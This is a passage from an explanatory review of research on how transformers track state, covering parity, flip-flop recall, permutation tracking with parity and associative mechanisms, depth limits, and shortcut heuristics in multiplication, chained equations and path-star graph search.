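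When a network composes the string in pairs, each block either switches the lamp or leaves it alone, however many pushes the block contains. A network that does this correctly should therefore handle unusual counts at a familiar length, and should fail only when a longer string needs another round of composition and no layers are left. A network that counts should fail on unusual counts even at a familiar length, so testing strings of one length with different numbers of 1s can help to tell the two methods apart.

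### What training found

Liu and colleagues trained networks similar to GPT-2, with between 1 and 16 layers, on 19 finite-state processes. The inputs were random sequences of 100 symbols, and the networks had to give the state after each symbol. For each process, the best of 20 training runs at a suitable depth was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same length.

The 19 included the reorderings of five objects. This is consistent with the fourth theorem, because seven rounds of pairwise composition are enough for 100 symbols, and 16 layers allow about two layers per round. Processes in which the order of symbols matters generally needed deeper networks, as the theory suggests.

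The best of 20 runs shows that training can find a good solution, but not that it usually does. Accuracy varied widely between runs, and in some it fell as training continued. Training was also less successful when the researchers hid some of the correct states at random. Transformers could then fail to find a good solution for the reorderings even at length 100. An LSTM, an older recurrent network that passes a running state from each token to the next, did well at every level of hiding.

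On parity, accuracy fell as the share of 1s in the test strings moved away from the 50% used in training. Both this drop and the one on rare counts are expected if the transformers count 1s, but not if they perform pairwise composition correctly. Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training, both for parity and for a task with nested brackets. LSTMs stayed at 100% in all of these tests, as did transformers that had learned to write out each state as they went.

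There is much less evidence from inside the networks. For the walk between two walls, Liu and colleagues published attention maps, which show how much weight a head gives to each earlier position. One head in the first layer spread its weight evenly, as a head that adds up moves would. Heads in the fourth layer concentrated on the places where the walk had touched the left or the right wall. This resembles the two-layer construction, and Liu and colleagues write in a caption that the construction "agrees with the solutions found in practice". They are more careful in the main text, where they do not claim that the trained networks use the methods in the proofs.

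The more cautious claim is better supported. An attention map shows which positions a head attends to, but not what information the head passes on or whether the answer depends on that information, and the paper reports no ablation of these heads. The maps also come from a different task, so the evidence for counting in parity is the pattern of errors. That pattern is good evidence that something in the network varies with the number of 1s, but it doesn't show where the network represents the count or converts it into an answer.

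### Remembering one bit

The other building block in the Krohn-Rhodes decomposition is a memory cell. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) tests it with a task in which the network has to recall one bit. Each string alternates between instructions and bits. "Write" stores the bit that follows it, the bit after "ignore" is random and doesn't matter, and after "read" the network has to produce the last bit written. In "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the answer is 0. A two-layer transformer can represent the solution, and the essential step needs only one attention head, which looks up the latest write.

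The training strings had 512 tokens, or 256 instructions. About 80% of the instructions were "ignore", and the rest were split evenly between "write" and "read". The researchers tested the networks on two kinds of unusual string of the same length. In sparse strings, 98% of instructions were "ignore", so the latest write could be far back. In dense strings, only 10% were "ignore", so the network had to pick the latest of many writes.

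Almost every transformer made no errors in some 26,500 reads on strings like those in training. On the unusual strings, the transformers made scattered errors, both long-range and short-range. Their error rate varied greatly between runs that differed only in random seed, and even from one moment to the next within a run. A small LSTM trained on a twentieth as much data made no errors in any of 100 runs.

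Across 10,625 trained transformers, some changes to the training method cut errors by a factor of ten or more, but only training on rare kinds of string came close to eliminating them. Six of the 25 models trained this way made no detectable errors in over 300,000 test reads of each kind. This puts their error rate below roughly one in 100,000 but doesn't prove that they learned a perfect rule.

A local rule alone can't explain these failures. A network that used only recent tokens would have to guess on most reads in sparse strings, but these networks got most of them right. It would also have no trouble with dense strings, where the answer is nearby.

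Liu and colleagues point instead to the way attention shares out its weight. Suppose the score of the correct write exceeds the score of every other token by $g$. With $n$ tokens in view, the weight on the correct write is

$$\frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + n - 1}.$$

If $g = 6$, this is about 96% with 20 tokens but only 45% with 500. A fixed lead has less effect as the sequence gets longer, and the lead can't grow without limit if the network's weights are bounded.

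The errors occur on sparse strings even though these are no longer than the training strings, because sparse strings have more irrelevant tokens between the write and the read. To find the *latest* write, a head must score recent tokens higher, which also raises the scores of everything after the write. As an invented example, suppose a head adds 30 points for each write and subtracts half a point for every token of distance. Writes in consecutive instructions are two tokens apart, so the later one leads by a single point and gets only 2.7 times as much weight. In a dense string, the older writes can therefore draw enough attention to cause an error. But once the latest write is more than 60 tokens back, its bonus no longer makes up for the distance, and the most recent tokens score higher. A stronger preference for recent tokens helps with dense strings and harms sparse ones. The researchers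 observed such a trade-off when they trained on more data of the original kind.

Training does little to make the model get the balance exactly right, because the most recent write is usually close to the read. In the training strings it was ten instructions back on average, and more than 100 back for fewer than three reads in 100,000. In sparse strings, the average distance would be about 100 instructions if the strings were long enough.

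Forcing attention to concentrate on one token removes the dilution, but attention can still land on the wrong one. On a string of 834 tokens with only two writes, a one-layer network with sharpened attention attended to the correct write at early positions, then drifted, and by the end was attending to recent reads instead. Other networks with sharpened attention kept attending to the first write in the string.

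The researchers also tried the task in plain English on language models, the largest with 20 billion parameters. In each text, Alice turned a light on or off, Bob ate fruit, and the model had to say whether the light was on. Every model became less accurate as the text grew longer. These models are now several generations old, and nobody examined whether their attention had failed in the same way.

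### One set of weights for every length

The logarithmic-depth theorem of 2022 gives a different network, with different weights, for each sequence length. It therefore doesn't show that any single network could work at both length 100 and length 200, as length generalisation requires.

Merrill and Sabharwal closed this gap in 2025. They construct a transformer that repeats a block of eight layers once for each doubling of the input length, then applies nine final layers. The weights are the same for every length. Their construction also keeps the residual stream, which the earlier proof left out.

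An ordinary transformer can't add repetitions for longer inputs, so its depth limits the input length it can handle. With weights chosen for a particular depth, the construction needs $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers for $n$ symbols. The brackets mean rounding up, since a network can't run part of a round. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for six rounds, or 64 symbols, and 80 layers for 18 rounds, or about 262,000 symbols. The paper's introduction gives higher figures, 107 and 440,000, because it leaves out the rounding.

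Merrill and Sabharwal also measured how depth affects what training finds, using the even reorderings of five objects. They trained on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 symbols and recorded the last position at which accuracy was still at least 95%, keeping the best run at each depth. The results fit the line

$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8,$$

where $d$ is the number of layers and $n$ is that last position. On this line, 6 layers reach about 23 symbols and 24 layers about 310. Width helped far less. In six-layer networks, doubling the size of the vectors extended the reach by only about seven symbols.

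These failures differ from parity's failure on unfamiliar counts because the test positions were all within the training range, and the networks had seen sequences of 1,024 symbols. The slope of 4.8 layers per doubling is close to the construction's 4, which suggests that training found a solution about as efficient. But Merrill and Sabharwal measured only accuracy, so the slope doesn't show that the networks combine symbols in pairs.

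### Four levels of state tracking

Parity and the flip-flop are both two-state processes, but changing any bit of a parity string changes the answer, while a flip-flop answer depends only on the latest write. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts finite-state processes by differences like this into four levels, each of which contains the one before.

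| Level | Typical update in a program | Can an idealised transformer of fixed depth handle every length? |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | Set `x` to 4 and never change it | Yes, even with a fixed number of bits per value |
| Aperiodic | Overwrite `x` with 2 (the flip-flop) | Yes, with precision that grows with length |
| Soluble | Add 5 to `x` and wrap around (parity) | Yes, with precision that grows with length |
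| General | Swap `x` and `y` | No, unless TC⁰ = NC¹ |

Precision matters because attention computes averages. A head that outputs 3/5 for three 1s in five bits must distinguish fractions that differ by 1/100 at length 100. At length 64,000 the fractions differ by 1/64,000, which takes about 16 bits to resolve, and no fixed number of bits is enough for every length. The positive results for the aperiodic and soluble levels also assume a simplified kind of attention that takes an exact average of only the highest-scoring tokens. With ordinary attention and extra precision only inside the averaging step, a transformer can handle some aperiodic processes but not all. How the hardware rounds its sums can also change which processes a transformer can handle.

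Trained networks fell short of what the theory allows. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* describes transformers with 275 million parameters that were trained on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and tested on sequences of up to 64,000. Even on r-trivial sequences, which a transformer can represent at every length, performance degraded just beyond 256 updates in some versions and at about ten times that length in others, depending on how position was encoded. On the general level, the transformers did not fully learn even the training lengths.

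Recurrent networks stayed accurate throughout on the first three levels but only partly on the fourth. Hybrids of the two designs did about as well as their recurrent parts, although Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, prove that a hybrid can represent some tasks that neither part can alone.

The same benchmark covers four commercial models released in 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna. All did well on the r-trivial and aperiodic levels, but their accuracy on soluble and general sequences fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. This is consistent with the order of difficulty in the theory, but it can't show whether these models count, compose or use a local rule, because the benchmark records only their answers. Smaller open models did much worse when the same updates were presented as changes to spreadsheet cells than when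 they were in the format of a familiar long-context test, which suggests that some of their errors come from misreading the problem rather than from failing to track the state.

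## A parity feature that narrows the answer in permutation tracking

Tracking the order of a few shuffled objects includes the parity task. Knowing whether the number of swaps was odd or even narrows down the final order but doesn't determine it. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers on this task and found evidence that some compute parity first and work out the rest separately, while others never separate the two. Both kinds succeed on lists of the lengths used in training but fail differently on longer ones.

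### Six orders, three of them even

Li and colleagues give an example with three objects, here called A, B and C, which start in that order. The first instruction swaps the last two objects, which gives ACB. The second is a rotation that moves the last object to the front, which gives BAC. The third swaps the first two, which gives ABC again.

Three objects have six possible orders. ABC, BCA and CAB can be reached from the start only by an even number of swaps, and ACB, BAC and CBA only by an odd number. A single swap is an odd instruction, and a rotation is even because it amounts to two swaps. The final order is odd exactly when the list contains an odd number of odd instructions. The list above contains two, so the answer must be ABC, BCA or CAB.

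A network that tracked only parity could narrow the six possible orders of three objects to three, so a random guess among them would be right a third of the time instead of a sixth. For five objects, parity narrows 120 orders to 60. The rearrangements of three objects form the group $S_3$, and those of five form $S_5$.

Parity depends on every instruction but not on their order. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 turns ABC into BCA, while doing the same swaps in reverse order gives CAB. Both results are even permutations, so a network needs something besides parity to tell them apart.

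### Four candidate algorithms

Li and colleagues describe four algorithms that a transformer might use. The *sequential* algorithm applies one more instruction in each layer. A twelve-layer network could follow only 13 instructions this way, since the first one doesn't need to be combined with an earlier one.

The *parallel* algorithm finds the final order in a fixed number of layers, however long the list. It works for three objects because they behave like the robot on a circular track, with three positions instead of eight. The existence of such an algorithm for five objects would contradict the conjecture that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰.

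The *associative* algorithm combines neighbouring blocks of instructions, as in the pairwise composition of finite-state processes. Here is an invented list of eight instructions, in which "swap 1–2" means swapping positions 1 and 2:

| Layers completed | Combined effect of each block, from left to right |
|---|---|
| 0 | swap 1–2; swap 2–3; last to front; swap 1–2; swap 2–3; last to front; last to front; swap 1–2 |
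| 1 | first to back; swap 2–3; swap 1–2; swap 2–3 |
| 2 | swap 1–2; first to back |
| 3 | swap 2–3 |

The whole list has the same effect as a single swap, which turns ABC into ACB.

The networks in the experiment have to give the order after every instruction, so each position in the list needs its own block. The block at instruction 8 starts with that instruction alone, and its span doubles at each layer, to 7–8, then 5–8, then 1–8. Blocks near the start of the list reach its beginning sooner, so the network has finished one of the eight answers before the first layer, two after the first, four after the second and all eight after the third.

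In the *parity-associative* algorithm, early layers find the parity of the final order by counting odd instructions. Later layers combine blocks to find the remaining information needed for the answer, which Li and colleagues call the parity complement. For three objects, the complement might narrow the answer to one of the pairs ABC/BAC, CAB/ACB or BCA/CBA, and parity then determines which member of the pair is correct. Li and colleagues know of no earlier proposal for this algorithm.

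### What patching and probing should show

To tell the algorithms apart, Li and colleagues ran each network on pairs of lists that differed only in the first instruction. They call one list clean and the other corrupted. During the corrupted run, they chose a layer and replaced the activity at every position from the start of the list up to some point with activity from the clean run. They then measured how far the answer moved back towards the clean one:

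$$\text{NLD} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

LD is the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. A value of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean answer, and 0 means it had no effect.

Because only the first instruction differs, this experiment tracks where information about that instruction moves. In the associative algorithm, the final answer depends on that information at position 2 after one layer and at position 4 after two. The patch must therefore cover one, two, four and then all eight positions as it moves up the layers. The other algorithms would produce different patterns, which Li and colleagues call signatures.

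| Algorithm | Positions the patch must cover, for eight instructions | Share of final orders a probe can read | Share of parities a probe can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8 | Rises steadily with depth | Rises steadily, or stays at chance |
| Parallel | 1 in the early layers, then all 8 | Reaches 100% at a fixed depth | Reaches 100% at a fixed depth |
| Associative | 1, 2, 4, 8 | Doubles with each layer | Doubles, or stays at chance |
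| Parity-associative | 1, 2, 4, 8 if the clean and corrupted answers have the same parity; otherwise 1, then all 8 | Doubles with each layer | Reaches 100% at a fixed, early depth |

The last patching pattern is the most informative. Suppose the clean answer is CAB, which is even, and the corrupted answer is odd. After the early layers, the last position already contains the corrupted parity. A patch that covers most of the list but not its end can restore the complement, which narrows the answer to CAB or ACB, but the network will combine it with the corrupted parity and answer ACB. When the clean and corrupted answers have the same parity, the same patch restores the clean answer completely. An average over both kinds of pair should therefore show a middle region with about half the full effect.

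### Two clusters of trained networks

For each of $S_3$ and $S_5$, Li and colleagues generated a million lists of 100 rearrangements and used 90% of them for training. In most experiments, they started from Pythia-160M, an open twelve-layer language model already trained on a large collection of text. They then trained it for 20 passes through the data, with the correct order as the target after every rearrangement.

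The resulting networks fell into two clusters, one with the associative signature and one with the parity-associative signature. Changing only the sequence of training examples sometimes moved a run from one cluster to the other. Patching and probing always gave the same classification for a given network. Li and colleagues found no sign of the sequential algorithm. They also found no sign of the fully parallel one, even on $S_3$, where a transformer could implement it.

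In parity-associative networks trained on $S_3$, a probe could read parity from early layers. At around layer 2, a probe for the full order gave the correct answer a probability of about one third, as expected if the network has computed only parity by then. When the clean and corrupted answers differed in parity, patches in the middle region produced answers with the wrong parity, as expected under the parity-associative algorithm. The patching result is stronger evidence than the probe results because it shows that the network's answer depends on a separate parity signal.

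Near the top of these networks, the vectors for the six orders form a triangular prism. Parity separates the two triangular ends, and the complement separates the three edges that join them. Different networks pair the orders differently. The structure is less regular for $S_5$, where the complement has 60 possible values. A three-dimensional view of one network showed two matching halves, one for odd orders and one for even, each with four clusters that mostly reflected the position of the first object.

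A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is missing. In some of the associative networks, a linear probe could read the full order at the last layer but could not read parity at any layer, even though the order determines parity. Both results can occur together. For example, if six points form a hexagon and alternate between odd and even, a straight line can cut off any one corner, but no straight line can separate the odd corners from the even ones.

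Li and colleagues also looked for *parity heads*, attention heads that favour odd instructions. They scored each head by the share of list lengths at which it gave odd instructions significantly more weight than even ones. In parity-associative networks, the top two heads scored 90% and 86% on $S_3$, and 84% and 81% on $S_5$. No head in the associative networks scored above 6%. Some parity heads responded to odd instructions in only part of the list, such as one near the middle and another near the end.

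These heads are consistent with the counting method, but they don't explain how the network counts. A head that attended only to odd instructions would output an average over them, which might not depend on how many there were. The network would need some other signal to get the number, such as a small attention weight on a fixed reference token.

### Parity first, then the full order

The two clusters differ early in training. Associative networks improve on parity and on the full order together, while parity-associative networks first learn to give the right parity across all 100 instructions and only then the exact order. Associative networks also tend to learn faster and end with a lower training error.

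Some networks stop after learning parity. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) describes small transformers that had to answer $S_5$ questions without writing out intermediate steps. Some training runs ended with accuracy between 0.7% and 1.0%, close to guessing among all 120 orders. The rest ended between 1.5% and 2.0%, close to guessing among the 60 orders that parity leaves. On a test scored only by exact answers, both groups would look like complete failures, although the second had learned parity.

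In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 networks first on lists of 10 instructions, then 25, 50 and 100. They hoped that parity would be less useful on short lists, so that this schedule would favour the associative algorithm. It had no clear effect, as two networks became associative and three parity-associative. After training on 25 instructions, all five got both parity and the full order right, so accuracy at that length did not distinguish the two clusters. When the lists grew to 50, only the associative networks could apply what they had learned at 25.

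### Parity outlasts the full order

Li and colleagues then tested the fully trained networks on sequences of different lengths. For each network, they recorded the length at which accuracy on the full order fell below 98% and the length at which accuracy on parity did. The two cutoffs were equal in associative networks, but in parity-associative networks the parity cutoff was much longer.

In a parity-associative network, the easy parity feature therefore stays accurate on longer inputs than the harder part of the computation does. At lengths between the two cutoffs, the network can give a wrong order that nearly always has the right parity. If it guessed evenly among the orders with that parity, its accuracy would fall towards one third on $S_3$ and one sixtieth on $S_5$. By contrast, a local rule such as copying the second-to-last name works on the shortest inputs and fails as they grow.

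Associative networks also tended to stay accurate on longer lists, so computing parity separately has a drawback. One possible reason is that the complement, which identifies the pair an order belongs to, is hard to combine across blocks. In the pairs ABC/BAC and CAB/ACB, for example, each order can stand for the rearrangement that produces it from ABC. Suppose the second of two blocks moves the last item to the front. If the first block does nothing, the result is CAB. If the first block swaps positions 1 and 2, the result is CBA, which belongs to the third pair. The two blocks have the same complements in both cases, but the results have different ones. The network therefore also needs the parity of the first block, however the even orders are paired with the odd ones. Li and colleagues describe this step only vaguely and suspect that trained networks handle it with brittle heuristics or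 memorisation.

Both kinds of network become much less accurate soon after the lists exceed the training length. In the ideal associative algorithm, each layer doubles the number of instructions covered, so seven layers cover 128 instructions and a twelve-layer network could cover 4,096. Trained networks may need more than one layer per doubling, though. The line that Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to networks trained on the even reorderings of five objects implies a limit of only about 55 symbols for twelve layers. The networks that Li and colleagues trained did better than that, but on a slightly different task and usually starting from pretrained weights.

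Depth alone is still a poor explanation. If depth set the limit, it would fall near 100, the length the experimenters happened to choose, only by coincidence. Depth also wouldn't explain why parity-associative networks trained on lists of 25 instructions failed at 50, when networks with the same algorithm can learn lists of 100.

A network that had learned the ideal algorithm in terms of relative distance could go from 100 to 128 instructions without learning anything new. It would combine blocks whose ends lie 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 places apart, and all of those distances occur in training. If a trained network failed within that range, its version of the algorithm would have to depend on the training length in some way.

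*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* offers a possible explanation. In its experiments, transformers shared little or nothing between their solutions for different sequence lengths, and sharing sometimes hurt performance, while recurrent networks used data from one length to improve on others. Solutions specific to each length would produce steep cutoffs. But the associative networks that moved from 25 to 50 instructions must have shared something, so separate solutions can't be the full explanation.

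### What shifts a network towards one algorithm

Architecture and starting weights had the largest effect on which algorithm a network learned, and size had little effect. GPT-2 networks split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, whether or not they were pretrained on text. Pythia networks tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained on text and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights.

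Li and colleagues could also push networks in a chosen direction:

- Training first on parity alone, before the full task, made networks parity-associative. This worked even on pretrained Pythia networks, which would otherwise tend to become associative.
- Adding a second training target that required an early layer to represent parity had the same effect. Networks usually coped better with longer lists if that layer also had to represent the current instruction.
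- Training first to predict the next token in artificial documents made randomly initialised networks associative every time. The documents contained only the six $S_3$ rearrangements, with some more frequent than others depending on the document's "topic". Documents of evenly random rearrangements had no such effect.

The parity-first results are good evidence that the parity feature helps determine the final mechanism, because when the experimenters changed what the network learned first, the mechanism changed too. The results with artificial documents are harder to interpret. The documents gave the networks practice at using context, but the experiment doesn't show why this would favour combining whole rearrangements.

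The effect of pretraining also seems to depend on the task's wording. Li and colleagues repeated the $S_3$ experiment with instructions in English, such as "Swap positions 2 and 3." This time the pretrained Pythia network had the parity-associative signature and the randomly initialized one looked associative, the reverse of the usual tendency. The pretrained network also found the final order in much earlier layers. Pretraining on text therefore doesn't reliably keep a network from using the parity feature.

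### How far the evidence reaches

Li and colleagues caution that their signatures are "necessary, but not sufficient" for the algorithms. A network that combines blocks must produce the doubling pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that it combines blocks exactly as the algorithm specifies. The main patching experiment follows only the first instruction, so any method that passes that instruction's effect along in doubling jumps would produce a similar pattern. The attention maps of associative networks show a tree, with later layers attending to more widely spaced positions, but it has redundant and crossing branches, and Li and colleagues suspect that several trees overlap.

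*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) suggests that transformers can also track order by adding up counts. It describes four-layer transformers trained on a process with three running totals, $x$, $y$ and $z$. One instruction adds 1 to $x$. Another adds 1 to $y$ and the current value of $x$ to $z$. Two more instructions undo these changes. Four of the first instruction followed by four of the second give $z = 16$, while reversing the order gives $z = 0$. The transformers got all three totals right about 98% of the time at positions 17 to 100, although accuracy fell to about 93% at position 100.

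In that experiment, changes to the network's running counts had roughly additive effects on its answer. That would make sense if the network found $z$ by summing how many times $x$ had gone up before each change to $y$, which needs no hierarchy of blocks. The two mechanisms that Li and colleagues found may therefore be specific to their task, and transformers may have other ways to track a state.

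The networks also had unusually direct help in training, because they saw the correct order after every instruction. *Ceiling of a Task* found that small transformers needed such running targets to learn even the parity of an $S_5$ result. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) similarly found that transformers needed frequent information about the current state to learn to track permutations presented as Python sessions that shuffle variables. Ordinary text and code rarely give the full state after each change.

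Large language models may not learn either mechanism from such text. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, open models, including two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, failed completely on the level that includes $S_5$. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* examined larger models on everyday descriptions of changing objects and found that they did not build up a state gradually across tokens or layers. Instead, they retrieved the relevant information and combined it at the last token. This may work when only a few changes affect the object in question, but in a long list of random rearrangements, almost every instruction can affect where an object ends up.

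## Matching familiar pieces in arithmetic, deduction and graph search

Multiplying long numbers, deducing one value from another and finding a route through a graph all take several steps that depend on earlier ones. Researchers have described four shortcuts that transformers use to answer such problems without a general method for those steps. Only some of these shortcuts fail because the input is longer.

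| What the model does | An input that breaks it | Does it fail with length? |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses pieces of calculations from its training data | A product with more digits than any in training | Yes |
| Adds up the numbers and ignores a minus sign in front of a variable | A problem that subtracts a variable | The subtraction causes the failure, and extra steps make it worse |
| Looks up the node that follows the last one on a path | The first choice, where several nodes follow | It fails even at the lengths used in training |
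| Combines many narrow rules about numbers | Pairs of numbers for which the rules give weak support | Unknown, because the experiments used only short prompts |

### Reusing pieces of a multiplication

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a calculation as a *computation graph*, in which each node is a value and arrows lead to it from the values that produce it. The graph for 7 × 49 starts from the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, so the last digit is 3 and the carry is 6. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, adding the carry gives 34, and joining 34 to the 3 gives 343. The longest chain in this graph has four steps: multiply, carry, add and join.

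Larger problems contain smaller ones. For example, the graph for 27 × 49 includes the whole graph for 7 × 49 = 343, along with 20 × 49 = 980 and the sum 343 + 980 = 1,323. A model that had often seen 7 × 49 in training could recall the 343. Dziri and colleagues call this *subgraph matching*. They argue that transformers recognise familiar parts of a calculation and combine them, without learning a procedure that works for any two numbers.

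To test this, they trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on multiplication problems with up to four digits per number. They included only problems whose two digit counts multiply to nine or less, such as three digits by three but not four by three. There are about 1.8 million such problems, and they held back a fifth for validation and testing. GPT-3 was almost perfect on unseen problems of the trained sizes, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it to write out every intermediate step. They also kept training on question-and-answer pairs for the equivalent of 60 passes through the data, which cost $50,000, but accuracy on larger problems did not improve.

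Writing out the steps removes the limit that depth places on a single pass, so that limit can't easily explain why models still fail with written steps. Small independent errors can't easily explain the drop in accuracy either. Long multiplication of two three-digit numbers needs nine one-digit products, and two four-digit numbers need sixteen. A model that got 99% of the smaller problems right would still get about 98% of the larger ones right if its error rate per product stayed the same.

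Dziri and colleagues also counted how often the partial computations in each test problem had appeared in the training data, and they attribute the model's successes partly to this exposure. This is not strong evidence for matching, because a model with a general but slightly unreliable method would also do best on the steps it had practised most. The researchers did not examine GPT-3's internals, and its weights were not public.

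Some digits of a product need even less work. Dziri and colleagues measure how much a set of inputs $X$ reveals about an output digit $Y$ with

$$\text{RelativeIG}(Y, X) = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)},$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The score is 0 if the inputs reveal nothing about the digit and 1 if they determine it. The last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their product, so any number ending in 7 times any number ending in 9 ends in 3. This local rule is correct at every length. The first digits of the two numbers are a less reliable guide to the first digit of the product. The models learned both patterns, which helps explain how a wrong answer can start and end with the right digits.

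In 2023, without extra training, ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit products right and GPT-4 got 59%. Accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) note in *The Depth Ceiling* that today's leading models routinely write long chains of reasoning. Many can also run a program to do the multiplication, so products of this size are no longer a serious obstacle for them.

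In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) had Llama-3-8B, an open model from 2024, immediately answer 2,520 multiplication problems with answers below 1,000. It got 75% right when the problems were in ordinary symbols and 97% when they were in Python code. These answers are much smaller than most of those in the 2023 test, so the scores are not directly comparable.

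### Ignoring what a minus sign applies to

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, studied chains of additions and subtractions such as this one:

- $m = 16 - 5$
- $z = m - 11$
- $b = z + 22$

Working through the steps gives $m = 11$, $z = 0$ and $b = 22$. A model could also get 22 by ignoring the letters and adding the signed numbers: 16 − 5 − 11 + 22. This shortcut works with the equations in any order, because the order of addition doesn't affect the sum.

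If the middle line is instead $z = 11 - m$, the correct answer is still 22, since $11 - 11 = 0$, but adding up the numbers gives 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44. The experiments used arithmetic modulo 23, in which numbers wrap around after 22, so 44 becomes 21. Adding up the numbers fails because it ignores the minus sign in front of $m$, which reverses the signs of both 16 and 5.

In general, the answer is

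$$\sum_i (-1)^{k_i} c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is a number with its own sign and $k_i$ is how many later steps subtract the variable that contains it. The shortcut treats every $k_i$ as zero. To do better, a network must find out whether each $k_i$ is odd or even, which is a parity problem. The task is in fact much like the robot on a circular track, with 23 positions and a turn whenever a step subtracts a variable. A transformer of fixed depth could therefore solve it exactly for equations in order, at any length.

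Lin and colleagues trained a twelve-layer version of GPT-2 from scratch on problems of one to five steps, and found that what it learned depended on the order of the equations in training. When the equations always came in the order of the calculation, the network scored 100% on these lengths, 99% on six steps and nearly 90% on seven. Activation patching showed that information moved from each equation to the next in progressively higher layers. When the researchers restricted each token's attention to the current equation, the network could no longer solve the problems. It recovered when they let tokens attend to the previous result as well. The network had learned a structured computation that generalised slightly beyond the training lengths.

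A second network, trained on shuffled equations, did much worse. These are its scores on problems whose equations were in the original order:

| Steps | No variables subtracted | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 83% | 35% |
| 4 | 100% | 33% | 8% |
| 5 | 92% | 20% | 4% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that this network relies on the commutativity shortcut, named after the fact that numbers can be added in any order. The bottom right figure supports their conclusion, since a random guess among 23 answers would be right about 4% of the time. But a network that only added numbers would also score about 4% on three-step problems with one subtracted variable, and this one scored 83%. It must have been able to handle a subtraction somehow in short problems, and that ability weakened as the problems grew.

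The average accuracy over all problems, which mixes these two effects, fell from 87% at three steps to 23% at six. In the test set, a quarter of the steps after the first subtracted a variable, so about 56% of three-step problems contained no such subtraction, compared with 24% of six-step problems. The shortcut alone would therefore score about 58% at three steps and 27% at six. The network did much better than that on short problems and slightly worse on long ones. A length sweep that didn't control for subtraction would make the shortcut look sensitive to length, because the longer problems contained more conflict inputs.

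Patching a network's internal activity showed that, in problems that didn't subtract a variable, the answer depended on activity at the numbers and the final position, but not at the variable names. When a problem did subtract a variable, activity at that variable's name also mattered. This is consistent with a network that simply adds up the numbers unless the problem requires more computation.

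However, the patched network was different from the one in the table. It had 24 layers and started from weights pretrained on text. With the equations in order, it scored 97% on five-step problems that subtracted three variables and 5% on those that subtracted four. These scores are hard to explain if the network simply added up numbers, because that method would already fail on problems that subtract one variable.

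Lin and colleagues also asked several large models from 2024 to solve three-step problems without written reasoning. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% on problems with no subtracted variables to about 30% on problems with two. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two, so the subtraction mattered more than the extra steps. The shortcut would explain this, but nobody inspected these models internally, and newer ones may behave differently.

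### Looking up the next node on a path

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces the *path-star task*. A star-shaped graph has $D$ arms of equal length that meet at a start node. The model receives all the connections in shuffled order, the start node, and a target node at the end of one arm. It must write the path from start to target.

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) gives an example graph with twelve arms, where the correct path from the start, 29, to the target, 2, is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2. The node names are random numbers, so they don't show which arm is which.

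Almost every step of this path is easy to learn. Standard training uses *teacher forcing*, where the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, regardless of what it would have predicted itself. Given 12, it only has to find the connection that starts there and copy the other end, 6. The same lookup leads from 6 to 59 and from 59 to 2. This rule is local because it uses one node and one connection and ignores the target until the end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by reading cues from its questioner.

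The lookup can't help with the first choice, because twelve connections start at 29. To find the right one, the model has to trace back from 2 to 59, then to 6, then to 12. Otherwise it can only guess, and it picks the right arm one time in twelve, or $1/D$ in general. If it picks the wrong arm, the lookup takes it to the wrong end.

Accuracy during training can look high even when the model has learned nothing about the target. Of the four nodes after the start, three are simple lookups and one is a guess, so such a model gets about 77% of them right when it sees the correct earlier nodes. Longer arms would raise this figure, but the model would still get only 1 in 12 complete paths right.

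Bachmann and Nagarajan confirmed that models learn the lookup. When given a wrong first node, the models followed the arm starting there even though it didn't lead to the target. The researchers trained and tested each model on graphs of the same size, so this is not a failure of length generalisation.

They blamed teacher forcing, because the lookup accounts for all the later nodes and leaves only one token from which to learn the search. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also describes the task as a textbook failure of next-token training. Frydenlund disputes how much this failure reveals about next-token training. He shows that small changes, such as hiding some of the correct nodes during training, make the task learnable with ordinary next-token prediction, and that a model can learn the task while still using the lookup. He attributes the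 difficulty to the search having several steps and the model never training on a shorter version.

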